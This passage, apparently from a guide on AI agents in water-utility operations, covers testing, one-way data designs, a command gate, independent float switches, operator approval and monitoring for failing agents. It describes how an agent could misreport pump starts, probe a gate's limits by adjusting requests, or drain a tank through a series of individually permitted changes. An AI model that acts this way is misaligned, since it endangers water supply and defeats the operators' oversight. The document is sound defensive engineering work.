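A larger plant needs a more systematic search. Lampe, Ohrt and Smith (2025), in *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, go through each step of an automatic sequence and consider what would happen if a value were missing or false, if someone altered the command, or if the calculation were corrupt. This takes a lot of engineers' time, so they advise teams to start with the most important data points. The method finds only the events that someone on the team thinks of, and a team looking for disasters could easily overlook slow harm, such as an agent that wears out a valve over two years.

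### Access and withdrawal

The utility can now choose the least access that solves its problem. In the tank example, someone might adjust the day and night levels a few times a year. An agent could suggest new levels from an exported copy of the historian, and an engineer could type them in, so the agent wouldn't need a live connection. If an agent does need a live connection, Lampe and Gold advise engineers to check every data point individually, because a point may be writable by default even though nobody needs to write to it.

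Conditions for withdrawing the agent belong in the same document as the business case. They are harder to agree on later, when staff have come to rely on it. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which a plant goes back to a system without AI. For the tank, the utility might withdraw the agent if any of these happen:

- The agent reports an action that the command log does not contain.
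- One of its actions takes the tank below 2.5 m.
- After twelve months, it has delivered less than half of the promised saving.
- The vendor withdraws the model or can no longer support it.

The last condition is easy to leave out. Lee expects a market correction in AI at some point and urges operators to find out what continuity commitments their vendors will give and whether the plant can run manually if a product disappears overnight. Operators who withdraw an agent also have to undo what it has started. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (Water Online, 2026) warns that stopping the program may not be enough. For example, a hold the agent has put on a pump could stay in force after the agent is gone.

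### Who should try

After the SANS summit in April 2026, Bochman concluded that only the very best-resourced water utilities should consider experimenting with agents in or near operations, and that even they might be better off without them. He advised the other 99% to "wait, watch and learn". The United States has about 500 large water and wastewater utilities and about 50,000 small and medium ones, by the industry association's count. Bochman thinks the risks are obvious while the rewards for water utilities remain to be seen, and that detecting an agent's built-in failures isn't part of a cybersecurity professional's job. He concedes that many small utilities have no security operations centre, so imperfect help from AI with security analysis might be better than what they have now.

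Supporters of adoption point to scarce staff. Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?* argues that filling a vacancy doesn't replace the judgement that kept the system stable at two in the morning, and favours preserving that judgement while leaving the operator in command. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* adds that agents are beginning to help utilities stay resilient, satisfy auditors and retain knowledge.

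They also point to savings, for which there is one good measurement. Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026), in *Green AI in Industry*, studied 164 French wastewater plants run by Veolia, where an AI system from the startup Purecontrol controls the blowers that supply air to the treatment basins. The plants adopted the system at different times, and it sometimes dropped out unexpectedly, so the economists could compare plants with and without it. Under full AI control, electricity use fell by 5.4% and spending on electricity by 8.2%, on average over the first ten weeks. The treated water was no dirtier. The AI's own electricity use was less than 1% of the savings.

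Vendors report larger gains. SUEZ's *Aquadvanced® Plant Driving Energy Efficiency and Operational Control at Elancourt WWTP* reports savings of 15% on energy and 18% on electricity costs at one French plant. Rockwell Automation estimates that AI control of aeration saved a water agency 2,330 kWh a day and more than $100,000 a year. These figures may be accurate, but vendors choose which plants to write about, so the average across 164 plants is a better guide to what a typical buyer would get.

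None of these savings came from a language-model agent. Purecontrol's system uses specialised models to forecast pollution and flow, then sends setpoints to the plant's existing automation. It also replaced thresholds that engineers had set when they commissioned the plants and had rarely updated since, so retuning those thresholds might have achieved some of the savings. Although the results are good evidence for putting forecasting software in the control loop, they provide almost no support for giving an agent a SCADA login.

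Vendors are moving towards more continuous control. RLCore's new tool for chemical dosing, pumping and aeration keeps learning as it runs, though operators can still take manual control, as reported in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. Most users are more cautious for now. Plants across the United States are using machine learning to advise operators rather than automate their work, according to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*. Abitbol and colleagues cite a Eurostat figure that only about 4% of European utilities and manufacturers used AI to automate workflows and decisions in 2025.

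A utility short of staff would gain the most from an agent that worked well, but it would also have the least chance of catching one that didn't. At the fictional utility in Wright and Lampe's workbook, staff need one to two hours to reach the remote pumping stations, while the town tank takes one hour to fall from 3 m to its fire reserve.

Bochman's advice therefore seems right for agents that can change anything on the plant. It is less convincing for an agent that works on an exported copy of the data, where the worst likely result is a bad report that an engineer has to check. Size is also a rough guide to readiness. A better criterion is whether the utility can run the tests below and pay someone to read the results. Some large utilities would not meet it, especially if they are in a hurry. Lee writes that boards, executives and investors are pushing for adoption, which puts pressure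 on testing schedules and reduces scrutiny of new vendors. Other large utilities may not have usable data yet, which is the lesson of Water Online's *We Bought The AI Tool Too Early*.

### Six tests, in order

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise starting with simple, quickly repeatable tests on equipment built for testing, then moving to more realistic tests. The agent should reach the working plant only after it has passed these tests. In *Agentic AI in OT* (2026), Krans and Idzikowski, who work for an engineering firm, expect a similar progression from monitoring to recommendations to autonomy. They say that most industrial deployments are still at the monitoring stage.

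Before the first test, the utility has to decide which actions count as harmful. For the tank, these might be any that would take the level below 2.5 m or make the pump start more than three times in an hour. The table gives possible criteria for an agent that the utility hopes will eventually adjust the pump's start level.

| Test | What happens | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent sees historian data up to a past moment and proposes an action | No harmful proposals; it notices every known sensor fault in the data |
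| Simulator with injected faults | The agent runs a simulated tank while testers freeze the level tag, change a unit, wear out the pump or raise demand | No harmful actions; it calls for help within ten minutes if no permitted action would work |
| Hardware in the loop | A real PLC controls the simulated tank | Every value arrives in the right unit; the pump returns to its normal levels if the agent or the link fails |
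| Shadow mode | The agent reads live data, and its proposals are recorded and not carried out | No harmful proposals over a period that includes peak demand |
| Human-approved actions | An operator accepts or rejects each proposal | No harmful proposals, including any that the operator rejects |
| Narrow automatic authority | The agent sets one start level, between 3 m and 4 m | The saving meets its target; no condition for withdrawal occurs |

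An agent can pass any of these tests and still be unsafe, for reasons that differ from one to the next.

Testers can replay recorded data to the agent, but the recording does not respond to the agent's decisions. If the agent would have started a pump at 21:00 and the operator waited until 22:00, all the later readings result from the operator's choice. Testers can therefore fairly score only the agent's first departure from what happened. Historians can also give the agent information from later in the recording. When a historian draws a straight line between stored values at 20:00 and 22:00, the level it returns for 21:00 depends partly on the 22:00 reading, which nobody had yet. Testers should withhold each value until the replay reaches the time when that value originally arrived.

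A simulator contains only the faults someone thought to include. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that the fault-recovery scenarios in their 2025 study were abstract state diagrams, not based on plant data or real alarm sequences. Krans and Idzikowski warn that models that are reliable in normal conditions can break down at physical extremes, so the tests should include an almost empty tank and the highest demand on record. The simulated tank must also keep draining while the agent computes its response. One way to keep a simulator accurate is to connect it to real equipment. ORNL, a US national laboratory, has paired a digital twin (a simulation updated with live data) with a miniature treatment plant at Orange County Water District in California, and the two constantly exchange feedback.

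Hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the agent writes to a spare PLC on a test bench, should catch errors such as writing "3" for a level of 3 m when the PLC expects a percentage. But the spare may have newer software than the PLC at the tank, or lack a change that a technician made years ago. Loading the program from the tank's PLC onto the spare reduces the difference.

In shadow mode, where the agent proposes actions but operators run the plant, high agreement with the operators can mean very little. The pump's normal cycle lasts six hours and includes one start and one stop. If the agent checks every ten minutes, it makes 36 decisions per cycle, and 34 of them should be to leave the pump alone. A program that never did anything would agree with the operators 94% of the time. Testers should score the starts and stops separately. They should also hide the proposals from operators, who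 might otherwise follow them and make the agent look better than it is. Because operators run the plant, shadow mode also doesn't test how the agent handles the results of its own decisions.

**Human-approved actions.** A tired operator may approve everything an agent proposes. A good one can make a bad agent look safe by rejecting its mistakes, and automatic checks hide errors in the same way. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a separate program check every plan, by rules or by simulation, before it reaches the plant. Such a program is a sensible safeguard, but testers should count what it blocks. At the Korean air-conditioning plant, testers who looked only at the equipment would have missed every command that the safety program blocked.

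An agent's success at one tank in a mild season is weak evidence that it will work at another tank or in a drought, which is a reason to keep its automatic authority narrow at first. Veolia expanded slowly. It began with two pilot plants and then recruited a wave of 50, with the first activation coming 19 months after that recruitment began. Each plant was also connected to the system for two or three months before the system took control.

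### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent takes a harmful action in a fraction *p* of its decisions, and that the decisions are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time.

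After 300 clean trials, the bound on the rate of harmful actions is 1%. An agent that makes 24 decisions a day makes 8,760 a year, so a 1% rate would mean about 88 harmful actions a year. To support a claim of fewer than one a year, the bound has to be below 1/8,760, which takes 3 × 8,760 = 26,280 clean trials.

| Clean trials | Upper bound | Harmful actions a year it still allows, at 24 decisions a day | Time needed in shadow mode |
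|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 88 | 12.5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 4 months |
| 26,280 | 0.011% | 1 | 3 years |

One harmful action during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the utility would need about 41,600 trials to support the same claim. If the vendor fixes the fault, the utility has to start the count again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent. An agent shared by twenty similar tanks makes twenty times as many decisions, so showing that the total is below one harmful action a year takes more than 500,000 trials with no harmful actions.

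Few utilities will keep an agent in shadow mode for three years. A simulator can get through 26,280 decisions in about ten days, at the average reply time of 34 seconds that Vyas and Mercangöz measured in their heater study. But the result then applies to the simulated tank and the mix of faults the testers chose. Shadow mode is more useful for finding where the real plant behaves differently from the simulator than for collecting a large number of decisions.

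Replaying a year of hourly historian data quickly yields 8,760 test decisions from the real plant, but they are rarely independent. On a quiet Tuesday, the agent faces nearly the same demand, sensors and instructions at 14:00 as at 13:00, so if it gets one decision right, it will probably get the other right too. The replay covers only 365 days, one summer and perhaps two sensor failures.

A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With 24 decisions a day and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 12.5, so the year of data is worth about 700 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 0.03% to 0.4%, which allows about 37 harmful actions a year instead of three. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and a utility would have to estimate the correlation from its own results. Repeating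 the same day a hundred times adds little evidence because it shows how much the model's answers vary but doesn't test new plant conditions.

Testers need to count the cases of each rare fault separately. If the level sensor is frozen for one hour in every thousand, 26,280 randomly chosen hours include only about 26 with a frozen sensor. Even if the agent handles all 26 correctly, it could still fail in 11% of such cases. Testers can do better by running 300 varied frozen-sensor cases in the simulator and doing the same for each other fault on their list.

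Some harms are so severe that trials are not a practical way to show they are rare enough. A utility might accept a burnt-out pump at most once a century. If the agent makes 24 decisions a day, it would take 2.6 million independent trials without a failure to support that rate. Fitting the timer relay and testing it is far easier.

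## Designing the connection to limit what an agent can do

Tests cover only the cases someone thought to try, so the utility also has to limit the damage an agent can do when it is wrong. Written instructions are a weak limit because a language model can misread them or follow other text that conflicts with them. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a laboratory coating machine. The control application enforces the limits, so the agent's abilities are "bounded by construction rather than by instruction". A utility can do the same with network equipment, permissions, ordinary code and wiring.

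### A read-only design, step by step

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partners in six other countries recommend a one-way route for sharing plant data in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. For the town tank, it could work like this:

1. A collector program inside the plant network reads the tags the agent needs, such as the tank's level, the pump's status and the flow to the town, with their timestamps and quality codes.
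2. The collector sends these values out to the industrial DMZ. No firewall rule lets a machine outside the plant open a connection into it.
3. A replica historian in the DMZ stores the values.
4. The agent logs in to the replica through an authenticated web interface, with an account that can only read.
5. The agent writes a report. An operator who agrees with its recommendation types the change into SCADA.

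An ordinary network connection carries traffic both ways once it is open, even if the plant side opened it, so an attacker who controlled the replica could send harmful replies to the collector. A data diode prevents this because its hardware passes data in only one direction, and a configuration mistake can't reverse it. The diode also blocks acknowledgements, so the collector can't confirm that a reading arrived. One remedy is to send a counter that goes up by one every minute. If the counter in the replica stops, the data are out of date, even if the readings look normal.

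This design stops the agent from sending commands and from overloading the historian that operators use. An attacker who takes over the agent gets a copy of some data but no route into the plant.

Bad advice can still affect the plant if an operator follows it. The replica also adds a new source of error because its data can lag behind the plant. Before acting on a recommendation, the operator should check the level on the SCADA screen, which doesn't depend on the replica.

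The data also remain exposed. A pressure or flow reading is normally useful only briefly, but CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model trained on such readings may retain them in statistical form. The utility's contract should state whether the vendor may train on the utility's data and where the vendor stores them. Sending less data also reduces the exposure. An agent that suggests new pump levels a few times a year can work from yesterday's values for three tags and no network diagrams.

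A utility that later wants to send the agent's results back into the plant might add a second diode pointing inwards. NCSC calls this an anti-pattern when software on the trusted side has to process the incoming data. Together the two diodes act as a two-way connection, so they need the same protections as a design that allows writing.

### A route for writing

The NCSC advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over OT. By that standard, an agent that writes setpoints is part of the control system and needs the same scrutiny as the rest of it.

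The agent can still do its job without an inbound connection to the plant network. It puts each request in a queue in the DMZ. A small program of ordinary code, called a gate, runs inside the plant network. Once a minute, the gate opens an outbound connection and collects the requests. It checks each one and writes the acceptable ones to the PLC. A one-minute delay does no harm at the tank.

**Identity.** ASD's ACSC and its partners advise giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and keeping a register of approved agents, so that the system can refuse any others. An agent should never use an engineer's login. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want the AI to be distinguishable from ordinary users and machines in logs. If an operator's question prompted the request, the operator's identity should be logged as well.

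**Permissions.** This agent needs write access to two tags, the pump's start level and stop level. Its credentials should expire when the job is done. A credential copied from a settings file then becomes useless within minutes, but an attacker who controls the agent's computer can request a new one. The gate should also check the agent's permission at every request. In one of the six agencies' examples, an attacker compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using authorisations it stored at start-up.

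**Tools.** The agent needs only two tools for the tank, one that reads its values and one that requests new levels. It has no tool for browsing tags or running scripts. NCSC recommends checking messages against a schema, an exact description of the permitted format, and rejecting any that don't match. A request for new levels contains only the tank's number, two levels in metres and an expiry time. None of these fields can hold a script or a paragraph of text.

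The six agencies also suggest separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles. One agent could read shift notes and fault reports and pass only numbers to a second agent that makes the requests. Prompt injection could still corrupt the numbers, so the gate has to check them as well.

The expiry time protects the tank when communications fail. Suppose the agent's levels expire after an hour unless it renews them, and the PLC then returns to its normal 3 m and 5 m. The timer has to run in the PLC, because if the link to the tank is down, nobody at the control centre can cancel the agent's setting.

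### Zones, conduits and zero trust

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. According to the NCSC's summary of the IEC 62443 model, engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and define controlled paths, called conduits, between them. The tank's connection might have five zones.

| Zone | Contents | Permitted conduits |
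|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent, tool server, link to the language model | Reads the replica historian; adds requests to the queue |
| Industrial DMZ | Replica historian, request queue | Receives data from the control centre; answers the gate |
| Control centre | SCADA server, historian, gate | Sends data out; collects requests; reads and writes the PLC |
| Pumping station | PLC, level sensor, pump | Exchanges data with the control centre only |
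| Independent protection | Float switch, timer relay | None; wired to the pump's circuit |

The agent and the gate have very different security needs, because the agent may process text from outside the utility using a model that nobody can check line by line, while the gate processes four fields with perhaps a hundred lines of code. Putting them in separate zones, rather than on the same server, prevents an attacker who takes over the agent from rewriting the gate.

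The US government's guide to zero trust in OT covers what happens inside and between such zones. In CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which five US agencies and departments published on 29 April, the starting assumption is that an intruder has already got in. A user or machine gets no trust just for being inside the network, and the system keeps checking its identity and circumstances. The guide doesn't discuss AI agents, but much of its advice applies to them:

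- **Permissions for each tag.** The agent can write the start and stop levels and has read access, at most, to everything else in the PLC.
- **Separate identity systems for office and plant.** The agent gets its plant identity from the OT side. An attacker who takes over the office directory can't then grant plant permissions.
- **Compensating controls for old equipment.** A PLC that can't verify identities relies on the gate to do so. A network rule blocks writes to it from anywhere except the gate and the SCADA server.
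- **Emergency access.** Operators can still run the pump if the identity system fails, for example from a switch at the pumping station.
- **Local self-sufficiency.** The pumping station keeps working when its links to other zones are down.

CISA warns against applying IT security wholesale to OT. For example, it prefers digital signatures to full encryption in many OT systems because equipment that communicates unencrypted can keep working when a certificate expires. When the agent's certificate expires, however, the gate should refuse the agent's requests while the pump keeps running at its normal levels.

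Neither framework covers whether a start level of 2.5 m is sensible tonight. A mistaken agent still passes all these checks if it has a valid identity and uses an approved conduit to write to a permitted tag. The gate therefore also has to examine the command itself.

### The command gate

The safety program at the Korean air-conditioning plant is a good model. Joo and Kim had it check, in order, whether the tag was on the permitted list, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently written a value to the plant. It then applied limits on the size of each step, the hourly and cumulative change, and the time between changes. After writing an accepted value, it read the value back. It recorded every command, accepted or refused.

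A gate for the town tank could handle each request for new start and stop levels as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Refuse the request if the agent's credential is invalid or the message has the wrong format.
2. Read the level and the pump's status from the PLC. Refuse if either reading is more than two minutes old or has a bad quality code.
3. Refuse if an operator has changed either level in the past four hours.
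4. Refuse if the start level is below 2.5 m, the stop level is above 5.5 m, or the gap between them is less than 0.5 m.
5. Refuse if either level would change by more than 0.5 m at once or 1 m in 24 hours, or if the agent's last change was less than an hour ago.
6. Refuse if the pump has already started three times in the past hour.
7. Otherwise, write both levels to the PLC and read them back. If they don't match, restore 3 m and 5 m and raise an alarm.
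8. Log every request with the readings, the result and, for a refusal, the rule that caused it. After three refusals in a day, block the agent until a person has reviewed them.

Step 4 blocks a start level of 0.3 m, whether the agent made a typing error or an attacker altered the value in the tool server. The 0.5 m gap also protects the motor. If the levels aren't changed, the pump can start at most once every 80 minutes, whatever the town's demand. Step 5 stops the agent from switching the pump on and off by moving the levels back and forth. It would also block the 2 m change between day and night levels, so the utility would leave that change to the clock in the PLC.

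Without the limit on refusals in step 8, an agent could keep adjusting its request until it found the most extreme value the gate allows.

A more complex gate can predict the effect of a command before allowing it. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes tests on a simulated distillation column, where a language model could change the targets every five minutes. The gate tried each proposal on a copy of the simulation and checked the outcome against nine limits. It corrected 318 actively harmful proposals. In cases where the agent tended to abandon its target without the gate, the gate cut the 95th-percentile accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77.

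However, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions happened because the column's normal target lay exactly on a safety limit, so the gate interfered with reasonable operation. The same would happen at the tank if the agent had to let the level fall to 2.5 m every evening. Staff who see constant refusals will be tempted to loosen the limits. An agent that normally keeps the level between 3 m and 5 m stays half a metre inside each limit.

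Setting limits for one tank takes an afternoon, but a large plant has thousands of tags. Vyas and colleagues expect the main cost of deploying their agent to be collecting and organising plant knowledge, including engineering drawings, interlock lists, operating limits and known faults. Software can extract some of this from documents, but people still have to review anything that affects safety. A gate needs much of the same information, and an error in one of its limits could go unnoticed for years.

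### A float switch with its own wiring

The gate's data check in step 2 would not catch the frozen level sensor, because the sensor's readings would still look new and good all night. The tank therefore needs protection that doesn't use those readings.

Suppose a float switch in the tank starts the pump when the water falls to 2.5 m. In the frozen-sensor case, the water falls from 4.5 m at 20:00 by 1.0 m an hour, so it reaches the switch after

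(4.5 − 2.5)/1.0 = 2 hours.

The pump starts at 22:00, when the tank still holds 150 m³ above the fire reserve. If the switch releases at 3.5 m, the pump then runs for two hours in every three, and the level stays between 2.5 m and 3.5 m while the screen still shows 4.5 m. If demand rises to 450 m³ an hour, the pump can only hold the level at 2.5 m. At any higher demand, the level falls even with the pump running.

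The switch needs its own float and cable. A line in the PLC's program that starts the pump below 2.5 m might be cheaper, but if it uses the same level sensor, its input will stay at 4.5 m all night and it will never start the pump, even if the reading has a second tag name. The switch's contact has to start the pump even when the PLC's output is off. It should not bypass the motor's protection, the timer relay or the local isolator, or it could start the pump while someone is working on it.

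Float switches also stick, and nobody notices until one is needed. A crew therefore has to test the switch regularly by moving the float and checking that the pump starts.

### Human approval

A person can catch problems that the gate has no rule for. For example, the fire service may have planned a hydrant test on the evening the agent wants to run the tank low. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that a system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The approval should also bypass the agent. A plant program should show the request to the operator and tie the approval to the exact values requested, so that approval for 3.5 m can't be used to write 2.5 m.

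Suppose that at 20:00, with the tank at 4.5 m, the agent sends a request to lower the start level so that the pump runs later, when power is cheaper. The operator needs to see more than the agent's summary.

| What the operator sees | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The exact change | Start level from 3.0 m to 2.5 m until 22:00 | The request as the gate received it |
| The state of the plant | Level 4.5 m, pump off, demand 300 m³ an hour, all with times and quality codes | SCADA server |
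| The likely effect | Pump starts at 22:00 instead of 21:30; half an hour's water above the fire reserve if it fails to start | A conventional calculation |
| Anything unusual | Hydrant test at 21:00 | Work orders and shift notes |
| The agent's reason | Power is cheaper from 22:00 | The agent, labelled as such |
| The deadline | 21:15; the start level stays at 3.0 m if nobody answers | The gate |

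The operator has 75 minutes, long enough to phone the fire service or look at the flow meter. Other processes leave far less time. In the simulated chemical plant, the fastest fault caused a shutdown within seven minutes. Operator approval is too slow for that, so fixed logic has to respond. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

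Frequent requests are harder to handle than short deadlines. An agent that makes 24 decisions a day for each of twenty tanks makes 480 a day, or one every three minutes. At two minutes per check, reviewing them all would take 16 hours a day. Operators would soon spend only a few seconds on each. If one request in 200 is harmful, an operator who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time and sees nearly the same results as one who checks carefully, so nothing in the daily routine discourages careless approval until a harmful request gets through.

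The remedy is to ask the operator for approval less often. The six agencies advise classifying actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone could reverse them. At the tank, the gate might allow start levels between 3 m and 4 m automatically and send anything else within its limits to an operator. If 5% of the 480 daily decisions went to the operator, that would be one request an hour. Nobody would review the other 95% in advance, so the utility should allow this only after the agent has passed its tests.

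Agents used for engineering work need stricter limits. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant for PLC programmers with four levels of access: giving advice, displaying code, compiling it, and deploying it to the PLC. An engineer triggers each compilation and must explicitly confirm each deployment. The researchers demonstrated the assistant on a small machine that sorts coloured discs. For a pumping station, one engineer's confirmation would not be enough, and new logic should also go through the utility's usual engineering and safety reviews.

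The six agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This could catch a random error, but it would do little about the frozen sensor, because a second agent that reads the same tag would also see 4.5 m. A utility can test its human approvers by occasionally sending them a harmful request that the gate will block even if they approve it.

### Keeping safety systems out of reach

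A safety instrumented system protects people only if the fault that creates the danger can't also disable the system. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous error a year, and the safety system fails to respond to one danger in 100. If the two are independent, an accident happens about once a century. Now suppose the agent can also change the safety system, and one in ten of its dangerous errors disables that system. The accident rate becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 a year, or about one every nine years, which is about eleven times as often.

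CISA's zero trust guide recommends separating control systems from safety systems, partly because attackers have targeted both. The industrial malware it lists includes Trisis, which attackers aimed at safety controllers. An agent with write access to such a controller would give an attacker another route to it. Vyas and colleagues would keep a language model subordinate to interlocks, safety instrumented systems and operators' procedures, and never give it authority to execute actions.

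An agent without write permission can still affect a safety system. An agent that creates work orders could schedule a bypass of a safety sensor for maintenance. An assistant on an engineer's laptop could open the software that programs the safety controller. Where a safety system and the ordinary controls share a sensor, a bad reading can make both respond incorrectly. The utility should require a person to authorise every bypass, every restart after a trip, and every change to a trip limit, using equipment the agent can't operate. The agent can still learn of trips from a one-way copy of the data.

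The coating machine has a simpler arrangement that suits ordinary interlocks. Commands from its agent pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operator's panel. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* acknowledges that nobody has deliberately tried to break this protection and that the interlocks have no model of the coating process. They can stop a forbidden machine action but can't check whether a permitted one will produce a good coating.

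### Harm within the limits

The tank's gate has a similar weakness, because it judges one request at a time. Suppose an agent is trying to save power and makes these four requests:

| Request | Start level | Stop level | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | 3.0 m to 2.5 m | 5.0 m to 4.5 m | Accept |
| Monday, 11:00 | 2.5 m | 4.5 m to 4.0 m | Accept |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | 2.5 m | 4.0 m to 3.5 m | Accept |
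| Tuesday, 14:00 | 2.5 m | 3.5 m to 3.0 m | Accept |

Each request is within every limit, but by Tuesday afternoon the average level has fallen from 2 m to 0.75 m above the fire reserve. If the pump fails, a crew has on average 45 minutes to fix it instead of two hours. The float switch doesn't help because it can't start a failed pump. The limit on daily change has only slowed the decline, which gives people more time to notice it. A rule that keeps the midpoint between the two levels above 3.5 m would prevent this sequence, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

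Other sequences involve several sites. If the agent raises the start level at twenty stations within the same minute, up to twenty pumps may start together. Twenty 100 kW pumps would add 2 MW of load to the local grid, and they might also draw water from the same main. A gate at each station would check only that station's change, which would look ordinary on its own, so the utility needs a shared limit on how many pumps can start at once.

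The same command can also be safe one day and dangerous the next. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) addresses this problem, which it calls state-dependent command safety, in systems that let people control industrial equipment in ordinary language. Raising the tank level at which the pump starts is usually harmless, but it could flood a trench if a crew has opened the main for repairs. The gate can't account for the crew unless someone gives it that information, so the crew should also lock the pump off at the isolator.

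ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may chain actions in unexpected sequences and turn small errors into large ones. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in the way the parts of a system interact. For each control action, analysts ask how it could cause harm if it came too early, too late, for too long or not at all. For example, starting the pump too late uses up the fire reserve, and starting it too often burns out the motor.

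The analysis should include actions that don't move any equipment. If an agent acknowledges a low-level alarm and then lowers the start level, operators may assume that a colleague is dealing with the alarm while the tank keeps draining. A limit on levels would not prevent this combination, but the utility can avoid it by never giving one agent permission to do both.

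## Detecting an agent that is failing

Some harmful actions will pass every limit in the gate, so the utility also needs a way to detect when its agent is failing. Many utilities already monitor their OT networks for intruders. That monitoring will catch some of an agent's failures, but it will miss most of the ones that leave a town short of water.

### What security monitoring catches

OT security monitoring compares network traffic with a record of normal traffic and with known attack patterns. NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires this monitoring of connections, devices and communications on the more important control networks of the North American grid. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2024) lists detecting unauthorised activity and software among the aims. Parsons's *ICS/OT Cybersecurity & AI* gives the example of an engineering workstation that starts communicating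 with a PLC in an unusual way, which could mean that someone is changing the control logic.

An authorised agent's requests are part of normal traffic from the day the utility connects it, and a request for the wrong pump levels may differ from a correct one by a single digit.

| What the agent does | Would network monitoring notice? | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Connects straight to a PLC for the first time | Yes | The firewall's log |
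| Uses an engineer's password | Probably, if that login has never come from the agent's server | The engineer |
| Requests a month of history for 200 boilers | Probably, from the volume of traffic | A slow historian |
| Writes "3" where the PLC expects a percentage | Only if the tool reads the values in commands | A range check |
| Acts on a frozen level | No | A mass balance |
| Reports a pump start that never happened | No, because there is no traffic to inspect | The control server's command log |
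| Runs the tank a little lower each week | No | Comparison with a simple controller |
| Behaves differently after a vendor's update | No | A nightly rerun of old decisions |

Bochman's claim that none of an agent's built-in failures register as anomalies is slightly too strong. An agent that goes beyond its task often has to use a new route or login. Monitoring tools are good at spotting those, but they are poor at judging whether a permitted command suits the state of the plant.

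Some tools also read control instructions and historian data, but combining the two is difficult. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* that industrial detectors typically watch one aspect of a system, such as message timing or the state of the process, and that it is unclear how to combine their alerts. Timing is also unreliable evidence. In their simulation, a disturbed wireless channel barely changed the average gap between messages on one link (about 46 milliseconds) but quadrupled its variation. *Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (2026) reports that a noisy channel caused constant false alerts, which made quiet periods indistinguishable from attacks. Monitoring a tank over a radio link might have the same problem.

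### A mass balance for the tank

Water cannot appear or vanish, so the tank's level has to change by the difference between what flows in and what flows out:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

With the pump off and the town drawing 300 m³ an hour, the change over five minutes should be

(0 − 300) × (1/12) / 300 = −0.083 m.

A small program can make this comparison every five minutes, but it has to allow for measurement noise. Suppose each level reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. A change is the difference between two readings, so the error in it has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 = 0.028 m. Engineers often set the alarm at three standard deviations, which here is 0.085 m.

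Suppose the level tag freezes at 4.5 m at 20:00. By 20:05 the expected level is 0.083 m below the reading, which is just inside the threshold. By 20:10 the gap is 0.167 m, about twice the threshold. The check detects the frozen reading in about ten minutes, 2 hours and 20 minutes before the water reaches the fire reserve.

The program must look back ten minutes to detect a frozen sensor. If it compared only neighbouring readings, it would find a gap of 0.083 m every time and raise no alarm all night. When the town draws only 100 m³ an hour, it has to look back 20 minutes. When the pump delivers exactly what the town draws, a frozen sensor gives the correct reading, so this kind of calculation can't detect the fault until the flows change.

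The flows have to come from meters, because demand estimated from a frozen level reading will always match that reading. The check also fails if an attacker falsifies the level and the demand together.

Independent sensors can help detect a failing agent. A pressure gauge at the foot of a water tank, with its own cable, should read about 9.8 kPa lower for every metre the water falls. The current in a pump's motor shows whether the pump is running, whatever the agent has reported. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or with their own senses. For a tank, this may mean climbing up to look inside.

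A related rule checks each pump's flow against whether it is running. A running pump should deliver about 450 m³ an hour, and a stopped one should deliver nothing. This catches the worn impeller, which the mass balance misses because the meter correctly reads 360 m³ an hour and the volumes still balance.

Neither rule tests the agent's judgement. If the agent sets the start level too low, at 0.3 m, the water level will still fall in line with conservation of mass, so the rules won't detect the mistake.

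### Results from test beds

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that produces about five gallons a minute and has a library of recorded attacks. Software found the rules in attack-free records. The researchers set each rule's tolerance at 1.5 times the error that normal data exceeded only 0.1% of the time, and counted an attack as caught if more than 1% of the readings broke a rule.

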